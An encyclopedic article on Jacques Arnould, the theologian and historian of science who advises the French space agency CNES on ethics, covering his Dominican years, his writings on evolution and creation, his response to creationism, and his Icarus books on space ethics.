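# Jacques Arnould: theologian, historian of science and ethics adviser at the French space agency

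## From agronomy and the Dominican order to the French space agency

Jacques Arnould, born in Metz in 1961, is a French agricultural engineer, historian of science and Catholic theologian. Since 2001 he has handled ethical questions at the Centre national d'études spatiales (CNES), the French space agency. He was a Dominican priest for more than twenty years before leaving the order in 2010. Most of his writing is about either evolution and the Christian doctrine of creation (the teaching that the world depends on God for its existence) or the ethics of space exploration, a subject he came to through CNES.

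CNES dates from December 1961. CNES says it is a programme agency, a technical centre and a space operator, and so has all the functions the French government needs to define and carry out its space strategy. It serves both civil and military programmes, and the ministries for the armed forces, the economy and research oversee it jointly.

A theologian is an unusual colleague at a space agency, but Arnould is there to raise questions that engineers don't settle. The SpaceWatch.Global podcast episode *Jacques Arnould, a tricky question for the entire space industry* introduces him as a man paid to ask uncomfortable questions about why money goes to one mission and not to another, and why people want spaceflight in the first place. Engineers can say what a mission will cost and whether it will work, but those answers don't determine whether anyone should fly it.

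Arnould's role at CNES was not religious, however. In *Propositions d'un responsable d'éthique*, Arnould (2007) described his approach at the agency as sociological, philosophical and, in the word he preferred, humanist. He discussed religion only in the last of the paper's five proposals, where he said he was glad to live in a secular state in which people can discuss religious questions in public settings. He wrote more freely about religion outside the agency. In 2004, while still a priest, he published *La lune dans le bénitier* ("The Moon in the Holy-Water Font"), a book on religion and spaceflight. Its premise is that priests and engineers look at the same sky, which earlier generations filled with gods and paradises and into which engineers now send satellites, probes and crews.

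### Training

IxTheo's *Arnould, Jacques 1961-*, an entry in a catalogue of theological literature, gives Arnould's place and year of birth and lists him as a Catholic theologian, historian of science and agricultural engineer. Université de Lorraine's *Jacques Arnould*, a short conference biography, adds that he holds two doctorates, one in the history of science and one in theology. Neither source names a school, a thesis subject or a date for his studies, nor does the introduction to an interview with him in IHU On-Line (2009), a Brazilian news service.

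The biographical line on the 2007 paper lists both doctorates, so he had completed them by then. A 1995 article describes him only as a theologian and agricultural engineer, but such a short byline doesn't prove that he had no doctorate at the time. The year he joined the Dominicans is also missing, but he must have joined before 1990, while still in his twenties, because he left in 2010 after more than twenty years as a Dominican priest.

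### A friar in Paris

The Dominicans, formally the Order of Preachers, are a Catholic religious order of friars devoted to preaching and study. The order began in Toulouse in 1215, according to *Les «Jacobins» dans la vie de Toulouse*, and had ties to universities almost from the start. According to *Fondation du couvent des frères prêcheurs à Paris*, a master of the University of Paris lodged friars from Toulouse in a hospice he owned in 1218 so that he could teach them theology there. The hospice became the priory of Saint-Jacques and the order's first house of study. A friar with technical training and two doctorates is less unusual in this tradition than he would be in most others.

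In 1995 Arnould was working at the Centre d'Études du Saulchoir, in the thirteenth arrondissement of Paris. The order's French province had created the centre for students and researchers to work and meet, through seminars and colloquia. It was open to theologians, philosophers and historians of religion, as well as people from sociology and the life sciences. While there, he published an opinion piece on biodiversity in a journal of environmental research, signed "Frère Jacques Arnould", in which he drew on both agronomy and theology.

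Arnould's *Une approche religieuse de la biodiversité* starts from the American historian Lynn White's famous 1967 accusation that the command in Genesis to fill the earth and subdue it gave the West a religious licence for its technological conquest of nature. Arnould grants that the charge has force but denies that it disqualifies Christians from speaking about ecology. He argues that the Judeo-Christian tradition has shaped the West too deeply to be dismissed without consideration. He also argues that people's dealings with their environment always have a sacred or religious element, so a theological analysis is useful, whether it is Christian, Muslim, Buddhist or animist. He notes that conservationists themselves use religious language when economic arguments seem too weak to give living species a value of their own.

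He then borrows the German theologian Johann Baptist Metz's distinction between the material principle of a system of thought, which is its foundation, and its formal principle, which gives it unity and shape. Christian thought, on this reading, rests on God and takes its shape from the human being. From the sixteenth century onwards, a form of humanism replaced God with the human being as the foundation of Western societies, so that the human being filled both roles. Arnould declines to put these societies on trial for the ecological crisis, which he thinks would be too easy for a Christian. But he holds that an arrogant human-centredness has endangered the planet's species, and looks in his own tradition for something to counter it.

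Arnould draws on Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican who wrote the *Summa Theologiae* as a manual for students. Aquinas asks there why many different things exist instead of one, and answers that their multitude comes from God, their inequality comes from God's wisdom, and all of them belong to a single world. He reasons that no single creature could reflect God's goodness, so creation needs variety. Arnould concludes that a Christian ought to be the first protector of living diversity, but he adds two limits. Christians should not worship what they protect, since worship belongs to God alone. And because Aquinas ranks creatures, no one may sacrifice the higher to the lower, or use a higher rank to justify despising the lower.

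Arnould concedes that a brief reading of one medieval author cannot settle the quarrel between ecologists and Christianity. A reader who does not believe in God can also accept the classification and still have no reason to accept the remedy, because the duty to protect species depends on the belief that their variety reflects their creator. Arnould answers this only in part, by arguing that the religious pole never quite disappears from human thinking. It becomes hidden, and people end up treating the number of species, or the human genome, as sacred without admitting it. This argument supports candour about one's foundations more than it supports his own. He later took a similar approach among engineers, looking for the myths behind an activity as well as its uses and risks.

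Arnould also served as prior, or head, of the Saint-Jacques community. BnF's *Couvent Saint-Jacques. Paris (1217-1791)* sets out the history of the house. The friars founded it in 1217 in the rue Saint-Jacques, the street that gave Dominicans their French nickname, "Jacobins". It closed during the Revolution. Father Lacordaire re-established it at a new address in 1849, and after several moves it now stands in the rue des Tanneries, near the old university quarter. The years of Arnould's priorate are not established, but he was certainly attached to the house in March 2008, when *Space and Religion* (Arnould, 2008) gave the priory as his postal address and listed a CNES e-mail address. For most of a decade he was openly both a friar and an adviser to the agency.

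### How CNES came to have an ethics adviser

Arnould himself gave the fullest account of the post's origin in a lecture to a French association concerned with the responsibility of scientists, apparently in late 2003. The association printed the lecture the next year as *Quelle éthique pour l'espace* (Arnould, 2004). In it, he tells two parallel stories that both begin in 1998.

One takes place at the European Space Agency (ESA), which has its head office in Paris. In Arnould's telling, its director general was drinking his morning coffee when it struck him that an agency doing such extraordinary things ought to give more thought to ethics. He thought the matter belonged to UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, whose offices were across the street. UNESCO set up an international working group on the use of outer space, chaired by Alain Pompidou, a professor who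 had followed space questions as a member of the European Parliament. After the group produced its report, *L'éthique de la politique spatiale* ("The Ethics of Space Policy"), UNESCO added a permanent sub-commission on space ethics to its world commission on the ethics of science and technology. Arnould dates the report to June 2001, but that date rests on his account alone and is best checked against the report itself.

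At CNES, too, the director general and a few colleagues began to ask whether the agency should think harder about ethics. They had no neighbour like UNESCO, so they used their own resources for a study, which Arnould led. It took somewhat longer than UNESCO's and ended in a book he wrote, *La Seconde Chance d'Icare* ("Icarus' Second Chance"), published in Paris by Cerf in 2001. CNES then created a post of *chargé de mission* for ethical questions and gave it to him. A *chargé de mission* is an adviser with a specific brief, usually without authority over decisions.

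The lecture gives no date for the creation of the post, but Arnould wrote in 2007 that CNES created it in 2001, after the publication of a report on space ethics. His footnote to the word "report" cites *La Seconde Chance d'Icare*, so the report and the book are the same work. *Jacques Arnould*, a contributor's note from Polytechnique Insights, also gives 2001 as the year he took charge of ethical issues at the agency.

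Arnould took part in the CNES story and could describe it at first hand. He learned the ESA story second-hand and tells it for a laugh, embellishing it with the coffee and the view from the office window. The order of events is plausible and the outcomes are public, but he reconstructed the two directors' thoughts, which are suspiciously similar.

In 1998 Arnould could offer CNES mainly a reputation in another field. The Lorraine biography lists seven books on living things, evolution and faith between 1996 and 2000, several published by Cerf and two co-written with scientists. In the lecture he apologised for not being a great specialist in the history of spaceflight. CNES had turned to someone who already knew how to write about science, belief and public disputes over both, and he learned the space business on the job.

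UNESCO's initiative led to an international committee, while the one at CNES led to a single post, held by Arnould. He acknowledged that other French research bodies, among them the CNRS (the national centre for scientific research), INSERM (medical research) and INRA (agronomy), had practised ethics for longer and gone further with it, while CNES had neither an ethics committee nor a secretariat for the subject. He did not quite regret this, remarking that everything has its time. He believed that CNES was the only space agency to have made the work a permanent function, and he hoped the role would last.

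In 2001, as the preliminary study neared its end, Arnould and his colleagues invited their counterparts in ethics at other French research organisations to the CNES pavilion at the Le Bourget air show. Getting into Le Bourget during the show is difficult, and several guests never arrived. Those who did found that no network linked the people who dealt with ethics in the country's main research bodies. They met again more than a year later at the École normale supérieure in Paris, with far more success, and INSERM took over running the network.

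### Leaving the order, keeping the post

Arnould left the Dominicans in 2010 and continued to work at CNES. Three later sources identify him without mentioning the order. The introduction to an interview by Chartier (2020) in the French weekly *La Vie* describes him as a historian of science, a theologian and the agency's ethics specialist. *Who goes there* (Arnould, 2022), an article on ethics and extraterrestrial life, lists his CNES affiliation. The poster for a lecture, *Dieu n'a pas besoin de preuves… mais nous oui !* (Université de Genève, 2023), describes him as a historian of science and theologian who reflects on the ethics of the conquest of space.

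Older descriptions of Arnould as a Dominican still circulate. The 2007 paper introduces him as a Dominican, the 2008 article as a Dominican priest, and IHU On-Line, in August 2009, as a Dominican friar. All three were correct when they appeared. But the IxTheo record, last revised in March 2019, lists him as a French Dominican nine years after he had ceased to be one. Libraries copy catalogue records from one another and seldom recheck a living author's biography, so a reader who sees the label should first check its date.

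Arnould gave his own account of this path in *En vérité* (2024), a book of conversations with Théo Moy, a journalist at the Catholic daily *La Croix*. He looks back on meeting researchers who explore Mars and the cosmos, on his time as prior of Saint-Jacques, and on nights of outreach among the prostitutes of the rue Saint-Denis. The publisher presents the dialogue between science and faith, care for the most vulnerable and ethics at CNES as commitments he pursued side by side during his years as a priest. He has kept his faith, which he lives as an unfinished search, and remains convinced that the Gospel matters to the present world. Much of the conversation concerns the Church's crises and future, and he criticizes clericalism, the excessive power of the clergy. He was still in charge of ethical questions at CNES when the book came out in April 2024.

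## Darwin, creation and the search for God in science

Before CNES approached him, Arnould had spent several years asking whether a Christian can accept what biologists have learned since Darwin and still say that God creates. He thinks a Christian can. Evolutionary biology explains how living kinds arose from earlier ones. The doctrine of creation is about the world's dependence on God, and would apply equally if species never changed. Neither fossils nor gaps in the fossil record are evidence for or against that dependence. Creationists, who believe that God made living kinds directly, treat the doctrine as a competing account of natural history. Advocates of intelligent design, who claim that living things are too complex to have evolved without a designing intelligence, treat God as one more cause for biologists to look for.

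*La réception de la théorie de l'évolution dans la théologie catholique* (Belambo Bedji, 2013), a Strasbourg thesis on three theologians including Arnould, traces official Catholic teaching from outright rejection of evolution, through acceptance of it as a hypothesis, to John Paul II's statement that it is more than a hypothesis. Popes still taught that God creates each human soul directly, and Benedict XVI said at his inaugural mass in 2005 that human beings are not an accidental and meaningless product of evolution. Chance was therefore harder for Catholics to accept than common ancestry, and Arnould devotes much of his books to it.

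### Chance and creation in the early books

Arnould began with the opponents of evolution, in *Les Créationnistes* (1996). Belambo Bedji, who refers readers to that book, uses "creationist" only for people who reject scientific results to defend the letter of a sacred text, not for everyone who believes in a creator. Some creationists read the six days of Genesis as twenty-four-hour days, while others read them as geological ages to reconcile the Bible with geology. Arnould instead describes time as open to God and to real novelty, with room for contingency and even for play, and he rules out any "separate creation" of one creature apart from the rest. He had taken a similar idea from Thomas Aquinas in 1995, when he wrote that creation is first a relation between the creator and all creatures, and only then a relation among the creatures themselves.

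*La Théologie après Darwin* (1998) is Arnould's systematic work on the subject. It moves from the evolution of living things to their creation, then to human nature and original sin, and ends with God's covenant. Arnould treats contingency, selection and purpose as the essential notions of Darwinism. Contingency means that a living thing might never have existed, or might have been different. Selection can work only on what is available, and here Arnould borrows the idea of a space of possibilities from the French biologist François Jacob. Each feature of an organ can vary only within limits, and the organ can exist only where those limits overlap. Life moves through this space by steps that are mostly unpredictable and irreversible. The resulting world is one that the constraints allowed, not the best possible one.

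Arnould has more trouble with purpose. Biologists often say "teleonomy" instead of "teleology" to describe the purposeful look of organisms without suggesting that anyone intended it. Arnould thinks the new word changes nothing. He argues that anyone who gives up determinism, whether by God or by blind nature, has to let some form of purpose back in. But he adds that this purpose requires nothing transcendent, since it comes entirely from processes that genetic information sets going. He therefore cannot use it as evidence for God, and does not try to. Yet Belambo Bedji reports that he also refuses to rule out a project in nature, however discreet. The two positions are compatible only if the project is something that believers find in the history of life but biologists have no means of detecting.

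In *Dieu, le singe et le big-bang* (2000), a book on some of the challenges science poses to Christians, Arnould calls fossils the memory of evolution's throws of the dice, and he denies that they record either strict determinism or a plan laid down in advance. He returns to the dice in *Les Moustaches du diable* (2003), where he points out that chance does not exist on its own, because a throw requires a cube with a different sign on each face. He adds that people recognise chance only afterwards, when the die has landed or the animal has lived long enough to reproduce. Arnould therefore disagrees with both the biologist Jacques Monod, who placed pure chance at the root of evolution, and believers who think God fixed the outcome at the start.

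If the history of life was open, believers need to explain what God was doing. Arnould answers that God creates in the present. In *Caïn a-t-il rencontré Néanderthal ?* (2008) he proposes replacing "in the beginning God created man" with the statement that God creates man today, as yesterday and tomorrow. Genesis then no longer ties believers to a chronology. In 1998 he had written that God keeps a distance from creatures so that each can have its own identity, and he admitted that human beings cannot understand most of this.

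Arnould writes that a believer may freely believe in divine creation, but he also concedes that this belief does nothing to remove the apparent absurdity of the laws and processes of the living world. Because the doctrine explains no particular fact, none can refute it, but an unbeliever who studies nature will also find no need for it. Arnould instead proposes an attitude of wonder and acknowledged ignorance towards living things.

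### The creationist campaign of 2007

In early 2007 French schools received copies of *L'Atlas de la création*, a book by the Turkish Islamist preacher Harun Yahya. Dunand (2008) collected some of the press coverage in *Apologie de la création*. On 4 January *Le Point* announced that the "no" to Darwin was gaining ground, and on 2 February *Le Monde* reported a creationist offensive aimed at French schools. Until then most French people had regarded creationism as American and Protestant, but Arnould had been writing about it for more than ten years.

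Speakers Academy, an agency that offers him for events, says demand for his talks began with the rise of creationist fervour in France from January 2007. The agency has an interest in presenting him as sought after, but other records support its account. On 16 March 2007, Arnould spoke at the Council of Europe about what creationism meant for European culture, science and religion. That September, the Luxembourg parliamentarian Anne Brasseur (2007) cited his judgement that Turkey was among the most active and best organised centres of the movement in *The dangers of creationism in education*, a report to the Council's Parliamentary Assembly. She concluded that creationism in any form, including intelligent design, had no place in science classes. The resolution that followed, the Council of Europe's *Les dangers du créationnisme dans l'éducation* (2007), says that it does not aim to fight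 a belief and objects only to passing a belief off as science, a distinction Arnould had been making since 1996.

In the subtitle of *Dieu versus Darwin*, his own book of that year, Arnould asks whether the creationists will triumph over science. He begins by admitting, in a passage that Dunand quotes, that he is tempted to dismiss the creationists as fanatics, as irritably as his evolutionist colleagues do. He looks more closely because he remembers that most creationists are Christians who read the same Bible as he does. He observes that by the middle of the twentieth century creation had become the most neglected doctrine of the Christian faith. If he is right, theologians share the blame for creationism, because they had left the subject to people who would read Genesis as a factual account. An English translation, *God vs Darwin*, came out in 2009.

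In *Dieu ou Darwin ?*, a lecture summary from about 2009, Arnould declares the old creationism dead or nearly so, along with its searches for Noah's ark and its claims of human footprints beside dinosaurs. The movement that has replaced it accepts the idea of evolution but adds a superior design, arguing that chance alone could not have produced such complex organisms. This argument attacks a position Arnould does not hold. In his account, chance never works alone, because it acts on existing structures, and selection and physical constraints limit what it can produce. In *A Creationist Onslaught on Europe?*, Arnould (2010) still thought the campaign against evolution serious enough to call for a response, and followed its spread from the United States into the Muslim world.

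Dunand, a French Protestant writing in a Reformed theological review, attacks him from the opposite side. He complains that the subtitle of *Dieu versus Darwin* equates evolutionism with science, when creationists dispute that evolution is scientific. He adds that creation and evolution cannot both be true unless someone weakens one of them. The first complaint fails, because the evidence for evolution does not depend on the wording of a subtitle. The second is harder to dismiss. Arnould reads Genesis as a statement about dependence on God, and he can reply that this is hardly a modern retreat, since Augustine taught that God created time itself and did not create within it. But he is still asking the many Christians who have taken Genesis to describe events to give up that reading.

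### Gould's separate domains and the dance step

In *Rocks of Ages* (1999), the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed to end the conflict between science and religion by treating them as non-overlapping magisteria, or domains in which one kind of teaching has authority. Science deals with what the universe consists of and why it works as it does, while religion deals with ultimate meaning and moral value. Neither has the authority to answer the other's questions.

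Arnould replied to Gould in the last of his five proposals of 2007. He wrote that science and religion may be unable to walk in step, but that they could try to find a dance step while taking care not to tread on each other's feet. The image is graceful, but he gives no example of such a step. Taken alone, it adds almost nothing to Gould's rule of separation, because the partners' main concern is still to keep out of each other's way.

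He makes a better case in an essay for the Revue Politique, written around 2020. He credits the old truce, under which science explains how and religion explains why, with bringing relative calm, and he criticises creationists for ignoring that calm. But he thinks the truce has weaknesses, above all in biology. Monod's *Chance and Necessity* had exposed them fifty years earlier by moving from the chemistry of mutation to humanity's place in the universe. Scientists now also supply much of the material from which people make myths about their origins and their end. In one section Arnould even asks whether the creationists might be right. He answers that they are wrong about the age of the universe, the fixity of species and the role of chance, but that they have a point when they object to some scientists' pretensions towards religion. His example is Richard Dawkins, the British biologist,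 who finds science reason enough to dispense with God.

This goes beyond Gould in at least one respect, because biology changes Arnould's theology. Since he accepts that evolution is contingent, he has to give up the picture of God as a clockmaker and of creation as finished. He also wants scientists to study religion itself, including its rites and how religious ideas survive in human memory, subjects that a strict separation would leave to believers. Theology has no comparable influence on science in his account. Theologians may criticise what scientists say about God, but Arnould gives no example of theology improving a scientific result, and his own doctrine of creation rules one out.

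### Scientists who speak of God

The truce also depends on scientists keeping out of theology, and Arnould cites physicists who did not. Stephen Hawking ended *A Brief History of Time* with the hope that a complete theory would let people know the mind of God. George Smoot, presenting the results of the COBE satellite in 1992, said that for a religious person it was like seeing God. In the Revue Politique essay, Arnould traces the habit to Einstein, who told a student that he wanted to know God's thoughts and that the rest was detail. He advises theologians to stay critical of such remarks, even when they come from prizewinners.

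*Sous le voile du cosmos* (2015) is entirely about this subject. Jean-François Stoffel, who reviewed it in 2017, agreed with its premise that scientists have become the new clergy, whose authority over the public makes their talk of God worth examining. He had hoped the book would classify their positions, so that readers could tell a deist from a pantheist and apply the same test to scientists it leaves out. He found instead a fairly conventional history of modern cosmology, from Einstein and Georges Lemaître to the multiverse, with the question of God in the foreground and plenty of anecdotes. He still recommended it as wholesome reading in a field full of poor popular books. The missing classification matters because Arnould complains that scientists use the word "God" loosely, and readers need a way to sort those uses before correcting them.

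The problem is hardest in the case of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a Jesuit and palaeontologist who helped to discover Peking Man. He insisted that readers take his *Le Phénomène humain* as a purely scientific work, although in it evolution rises towards a final point, Omega, which he identified with Christ. Rome never let him publish it. Arnould wrote about Teilhard in *Darwin, Teilhard de Chardin et Cie* (1996) and later published a full biography of him.

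*Teilhard de Chardin, portrait d'une idole oubliée* (2005), a review in the online journal EspacesTemps.net, praises Arnould's biography as a portrait of a traveller and scholar, and calls the chapter on the Peking excavations its best part. The reviewer mainly objects that the book doesn't place Teilhard in any intellectual history. Arnould mentions natural theology, the long tradition of inferring a designer from the order of nature, only to say that Teilhard seems to have attached little importance to it. The reviewer replies that a thinker can belong to a tradition without citing it.

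The book is also weak on the Piltdown forgery, a fake fossil skull from southern England that combined human and ape features. Gould had accused Teilhard of taking part in the hoax. Arnould concludes that he was innocent, but relies mainly on second-hand documents, and the reviewer was surprised at how loose the arguments were. The book therefore doesn't settle the charge.

The same reviewer asks how Teilhard's directed evolution differs from intelligent design, and complains that Arnould never raises the question, even though he had the material in his earlier work. The omission was more noticeable because Cardinal Schönborn of Vienna had written in the *New York Times* in July 2005 that design in nature was real and evident. It also affects Arnould's own theology, because he describes the history of life as a series of dice throws without a plan laid down in advance, whereas Teilhard describes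 an arrow pointing at Christ. If Arnould wants to draw on both ideas, he needs to explain how they fit together.

### God in orbit and on other worlds

Arnould also applied these questions to space. *Space and Religion*, his 2008 article in the journal *Zygon*, contrasts the many traditions that place gods in the sky with the caution of the biblical writers. The first chapter of Genesis calls the Sun and Moon lights instead of naming them, and gives them practical work, so that nobody will worship them. He argues that the creation stories, strictly speaking, do not place God in the heavens, which keeps God distinct from the world and free to come near it. On this reading, Yuri Gagarin's joke that he had not seen God up there was no threat to Christianity. Arnould is equally cool towards the astronomers who claim each Christmas to have identified the star of Bethlehem, because he thinks the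 point of scripture is what God wants to reveal, not the movements of the stars.

Astronauts and the people who launch them have been less careful to keep science and religion apart. The crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis in lunar orbit at Christmas 1968, and Buzz Aldrin took communion on the Moon before stepping outside. An Orthodox priest sprinkled holy water on a crew leaving Baikonur. Engineers on the early Ariane launches placed candles in the church at Kourou, in French Guiana, and one of them recalled that the flights failed when they forgot. Arnould concludes that space leads people back to the question of God, but his stories show only that people bring their religion and superstitions to dangerous work. He himself notes that many now seek such intense experiences without reference to religion. His claim that space raises the question of meaning without supplying clear answers is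 better supported.

A discovery of life elsewhere would put more pressure on doctrine. Jill Tarter, an American astronomer known for her search for extraterrestrial intelligence, expects that it would end the monotheistic religions. The Revue Politique essay cites against her a survey by the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters, who questioned about 1,300 people across seven religions or religious currents. More than 80 per cent said that confirmed contact would not endanger their own faith or their tradition, and non-believers expected more damage to religion than believers did. Arnould takes this as a sign of real resilience. It certainly shows confidence, but people are poor at predicting how they will react to something that has never happened.

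In *Turbulences dans l'univers* (2017), Arnould asks readers to suppose that evolved and perhaps intelligent life exists elsewhere, and then to re-examine the foundations of Christianity. The hardest case is the Incarnation, the belief that God became human in Jesus, on one planet and at one time, to save humanity from sin. If other intelligent beings have also sinned, then either the events on Earth save them too, God has become incarnate on their worlds as well, or God forgives them in some other way. Christians have usually avoided this choice by denying that such beings exist, are human, or descend from Adam and share his guilt. Arnould prefers to rethink the doctrine, drawing on Teilhard, who had imagined a cosmic Christ appearing in different forms on different worlds.

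In 1995 Arnould had already discussed Aquinas's teaching that all creatures belong to a single world, which seems to exclude other worlds. He read it less as a denial of many worlds than as a claim that all creatures are related through their one creator, although he granted that Aristotle's influence would have inclined Aquinas to reject many worlds. If creation is that relation, it can easily include inhabitants of other planets. The Incarnation is harder to extend to them because it concerns one particular creature.

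Stoffel regretted the lack of a classification in this book, as he had in the earlier one. The first part of *Turbulences* surveys opinions on other worlds from Epicurus to the twentieth century in more than a hundred pages. He found it informative but of little use to historians, because it gives no references and draws no conclusions. He still welcomed the book as good popular writing. His sharpest criticism concerns the second part, where Arnould repeatedly dismisses human-centredness as a kind of make-up on the face of Christianity. Stoffel objected that this human-centredness comes from the Bible itself. The objection is strong, and Arnould's own earlier work adds to it, because the last part of his 1995 article argued for a "Christian anthropocentrism" founded on God. Arnould may have had good reasons to change his mind, or may have meant a different kind of human-centredness, but he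 needed to explain which in a book that asks Christians to give up their place at the centre.

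## The Icarus books and the case for space ethics

The study that Arnould led for CNES reached bookshops on 3 October 2001 as *La Seconde Chance d'Icare* (Arnould, 2001), subtitled *Pour une éthique de l'espace* ("For an Ethics of Space"). It came out of collaboration within the agency but was meant for a wide public, so that people outside the space business could join the debate. In July 2011 Springer published an English book, *Icarus' Second Chance: The Basis and Perspectives of Space Ethics* (Arnould, 2011), which has 201 pages and a foreword by Buzz Aldrin. Both books are about space ethics, the study of what people ought to do in, through and about outer space, as distinct from what space law requires.

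### A translation or a new book?

A bookseller's entry for the 2013 paperback of *Icarus' Second Chance* gives *La Seconde Chance d'Icare* as the original title, which would make the book a translation. Springer instead describes it as the result of ten years of research by CNES with ESA, NASA and above all the European Space Policy Institute, a research centre in Vienna.

Arnould's notes show that both descriptions are partly right. He did more than have the French text translated, since he cites two works from 2006 in the chapter *The Greater Earth* and a web page he consulted in January 2010 in *Exploration*. When he reuses quotations from the 2001 book, he cites it by page number as a separate work. The English book is best described as a revised and updated version. He kept the title, the myth and some of the quotations, but only a page-by-page comparison would show how much he rewrote.

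The English book covers much more than the conduct of space agencies. Its ten chapters include a short history of space ethics, a reading of the Icarus myth, and discussions of the Earth as a spaceship and the motives for exploration. Two others are titled "A threatening sky" and "Invaders", and the last is about the place of human beings. Arnould starts in *Is the sky open to us?* with Walter Pons, a German author who asked that question in 1960, a year before Yuri Gagarin's flight. Pons answered that people cannot really know the world unless they first know themselves. Arnould connects this answer to Socrates. The old motto at Delphi was to know yourself and leave the world to the gods, and Socrates turned it into a promise that self-knowledge would lead to knowledge of the universe and the gods as well. From then on, human beings had to make their own decisions instead of waiting for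 an oracle. For spaceflight, this means that people have to examine their own reasons for going.

The chapter on the "greater Earth" deals with ownership. Arnould quotes Michel Voeckel, who wrote in 1990 that the world seemed ready to accept that no nation may appropriate certain spaces and resources, but not to let all countries, rich and poor, decide democratically what happens to the profits. Arnould gave a small example of the problem in his late 2003 lecture, *Quelle éthique pour l'espace*. An American company proposed to drop customers' personal belongings on the Moon and charge by weight, so a visiting card would cost less than a painting. The company had apparently obtained permission from the United States government, which consulted no other country.

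### Icarus among the engineers

When Arnould began to work on ethics at CNES, he did not know how to introduce the subject to his colleagues, mostly engineers, so he talked to them about mythology. Their own myth, he recalled in 2007, was that of Icarus, and the conversation soon moved beyond its lesson about disaster to pleasure and dreams. He also started with myth because he thinks that societies support or resist a science partly because of the myths behind it, and that biology has inherited some very suspicious ones. The philosopher Dominique Lecourt had shown that Prometheus, Faust and Frankenstein still shape how people see science, but Arnould thought that other myths could work in its favour.

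Arnould once asked Didier Sicard, then president of France's national ethics committee, what room the committee left for imagination. The question surprised Sicard. Arnould conceded that it was an odd question, unless he meant imagining risks and catastrophes, but he also wanted people to imagine new prospects for humanity.

The myth of Icarus is usually told as a story about pride. He flies too close to the sun, the wax in his wings melts, and he falls into the sea, while his father Daedalus, who made the wings, arrives safely. Arnould accepts that pride has a part in spaceflight, but he points out that Icarus and Daedalus flew because they were prisoners on Crete and had no other way out. He thinks people are also drawn to space by the wish to escape and by the pleasure of flying, despite the danger.

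The ancient sources support him on both points. In Ovid's version, Icarus has begun to enjoy the flight when he leaves his father's course, but this pleasure leads directly to his fall, so Arnould cannot invoke one without the other. Daedalus may be the more troubling figure for an audience of engineers. He designed the equipment, knew its limits and explained them, and his passenger still died. Arnould mentions Daedalus mainly as the survivor, and so passes over the part of the story closest to his colleagues' work.

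### Springs and remits

Arnould raises the question of responsibility through a pun on the French word *ressort*. A *ressort* is a spring, and a person with *ressort* has drive, but a matter that is *du ressort de* someone falls within that person's remit. Arnould chose the word because engineers can picture a spring, and he uses it to connect what drives an activity with who is answerable for it. He thinks an ethical inquiry has to deal with purpose and responsibility together.

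He then divides the *ressorts*, or driving forces, of spaceflight into practical, logical and mythical ones. The practical ones include communications, Earth observation and satellite positioning. He calls science and military defence logical because a state will naturally support them as long as money is not too short. Here he borrows from the astrophysicist Roger Bonnet, who called the sword and the laboratory bench the two founders of spaceflight. The mythical *ressorts* include Icarus and the science fiction that helped to win support for the American programme. Arnould insists on them because he thinks nobody can judge an activity by its uses and risks alone.

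The scheme brings out motives that a budget document would omit. Arnould uses it similarly in *Exploration*, where he grants that competition and the display of technical and political ambition are among the main reasons countries explore, but asks readers not to forget the human and biological urge underneath. But the list covers only half of the pun. Arnould sorts the motives for spaceflight without a matching account of who must answer for what, beyond observing that space law for now holds only states responsible. Calling a motive "logical" also does not make it a justification, since a government may have every reason of state to build a military satellite and still be wrong to build it.

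He ends the lecture with humanism, in a wider sense than the Renaissance one. While finishing the 2001 book, he had found a definition he liked, in which humanism shrinks the world to human dimensions and expands human beings to the dimensions of the world. He thinks spaceflight does both. Telescopes and probes bring an ever larger cosmos within human reach and extend human beings into it. He therefore regards ethical questioning as part of the duty to be human, or to become so.

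In *The place of humans*, the last chapter of the English book, he returns to the theme with Johannes Kepler, who wrote to Galileo in 1610 that once people had mastered flight, many would be unafraid of the empty wastes. The chapter's notes also cite Hans Jonas, the philosopher of responsibility in a technological age, and John Rawls's theory of justice. The humanist definition is attractive, but it fits almost any mission, so it can't help an agency choose between a spy satellite and a telescope, which both extend human sight.

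### The end of Galileo

In September 2003 NASA deliberately destroyed its Galileo probe by sending it into Jupiter. Within a few months, Arnould told an audience that this case seemed to him central to space ethics.

Galileo had spent years orbiting Jupiter and studying its moons, including Europa, which has an icy surface with perhaps liquid water underneath and, possibly, traces of life. Arnould argues that a probe left to drift might one day crash on Europa and contaminate it, and that nobody should allow this. The controllers therefore used the last of the fuel to send the probe into Jupiter, which it could not harm. Arnould calls this an ethical approach, aimed at continuing the scientific exploration of Jupiter, and especially Europa, under the best conditions.

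NASA had started to prepare the decision more than three years earlier. Spaceflight Now reported in July 2000 that the agency had asked a committee of the National Academies how the mission should end. The committee replied in a letter, the National Research Council's *Scientific Assessment of Options for the Disposal of the Galileo Spacecraft*, that it was unrealistic to expect the spacecraft to remain controllable and useful indefinitely. Vacuum and radiation had probably killed many of the microbes on board, but nobody could be certain that none had survived, or that an impact on Europa would kill the rest. The committee therefore had serious objections to any disposal there, intentional or not. One alternative, a route past the moons Io and Amalthea, did not fit the budget. NASA preferred disposal in Jupiter for operational reasons, and the committee agreed.

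The National Research Council letter also recommended that the Galileo team calculate the probability of hitting Europa if they lost control of the spacecraft after a particular flyby, and the probability that a collision would contaminate the moon's ocean. Without that analysis, the committee would not give an unequivocal recommendation. Specialists in planetary protection, the measures that keep spacecraft from carrying Earth's microbes to other worlds or foreign ones back, commonly work with a limit of one chance in ten thousand. The figure dates from 1963, when Leonard Jaffe of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed it for Mars. Jaffe assumed that three-quarters of the missions looking for life there would fail to return useful data, and that robots were much less likely than human visitors to contaminate the planet. Engineers can calculate whether a mission stays under such a limit,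 but someone first has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and to whom or what.

There are two reasons for protecting Europa. One is that contamination would ruin the search for life, since scientists might find only organisms they had brought from Earth. The other is that Europa's own organisms, if there are any, may deserve protection for their own sake. The National Research Council's *A Science Strategy for the Exploration of Europa* (1999) set out both positions without weighing them against each other. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell draws the same distinction. In *Planetary protection*, he argues that microbes have intrinsic value, although he admits that the principle can only be theoretical for individual microbes.

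Arnould gave both reasons when he explained why engineers had sterilised the small lander on Mars Express, a European probe then on its way to Mars. With Galileo, however, he cites only the future of scientific exploration, a reason that a scientist with no interest in the moral standing of microbes could accept. This leaves open what was specifically ethical about the decision, though it doesn't make the decision unethical.

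It was also an easy case, because the probe was near the end of its useful life, sending it into Jupiter was a safe and affordable way to dispose of it, and both reasons for protecting Europa supported the same decision.

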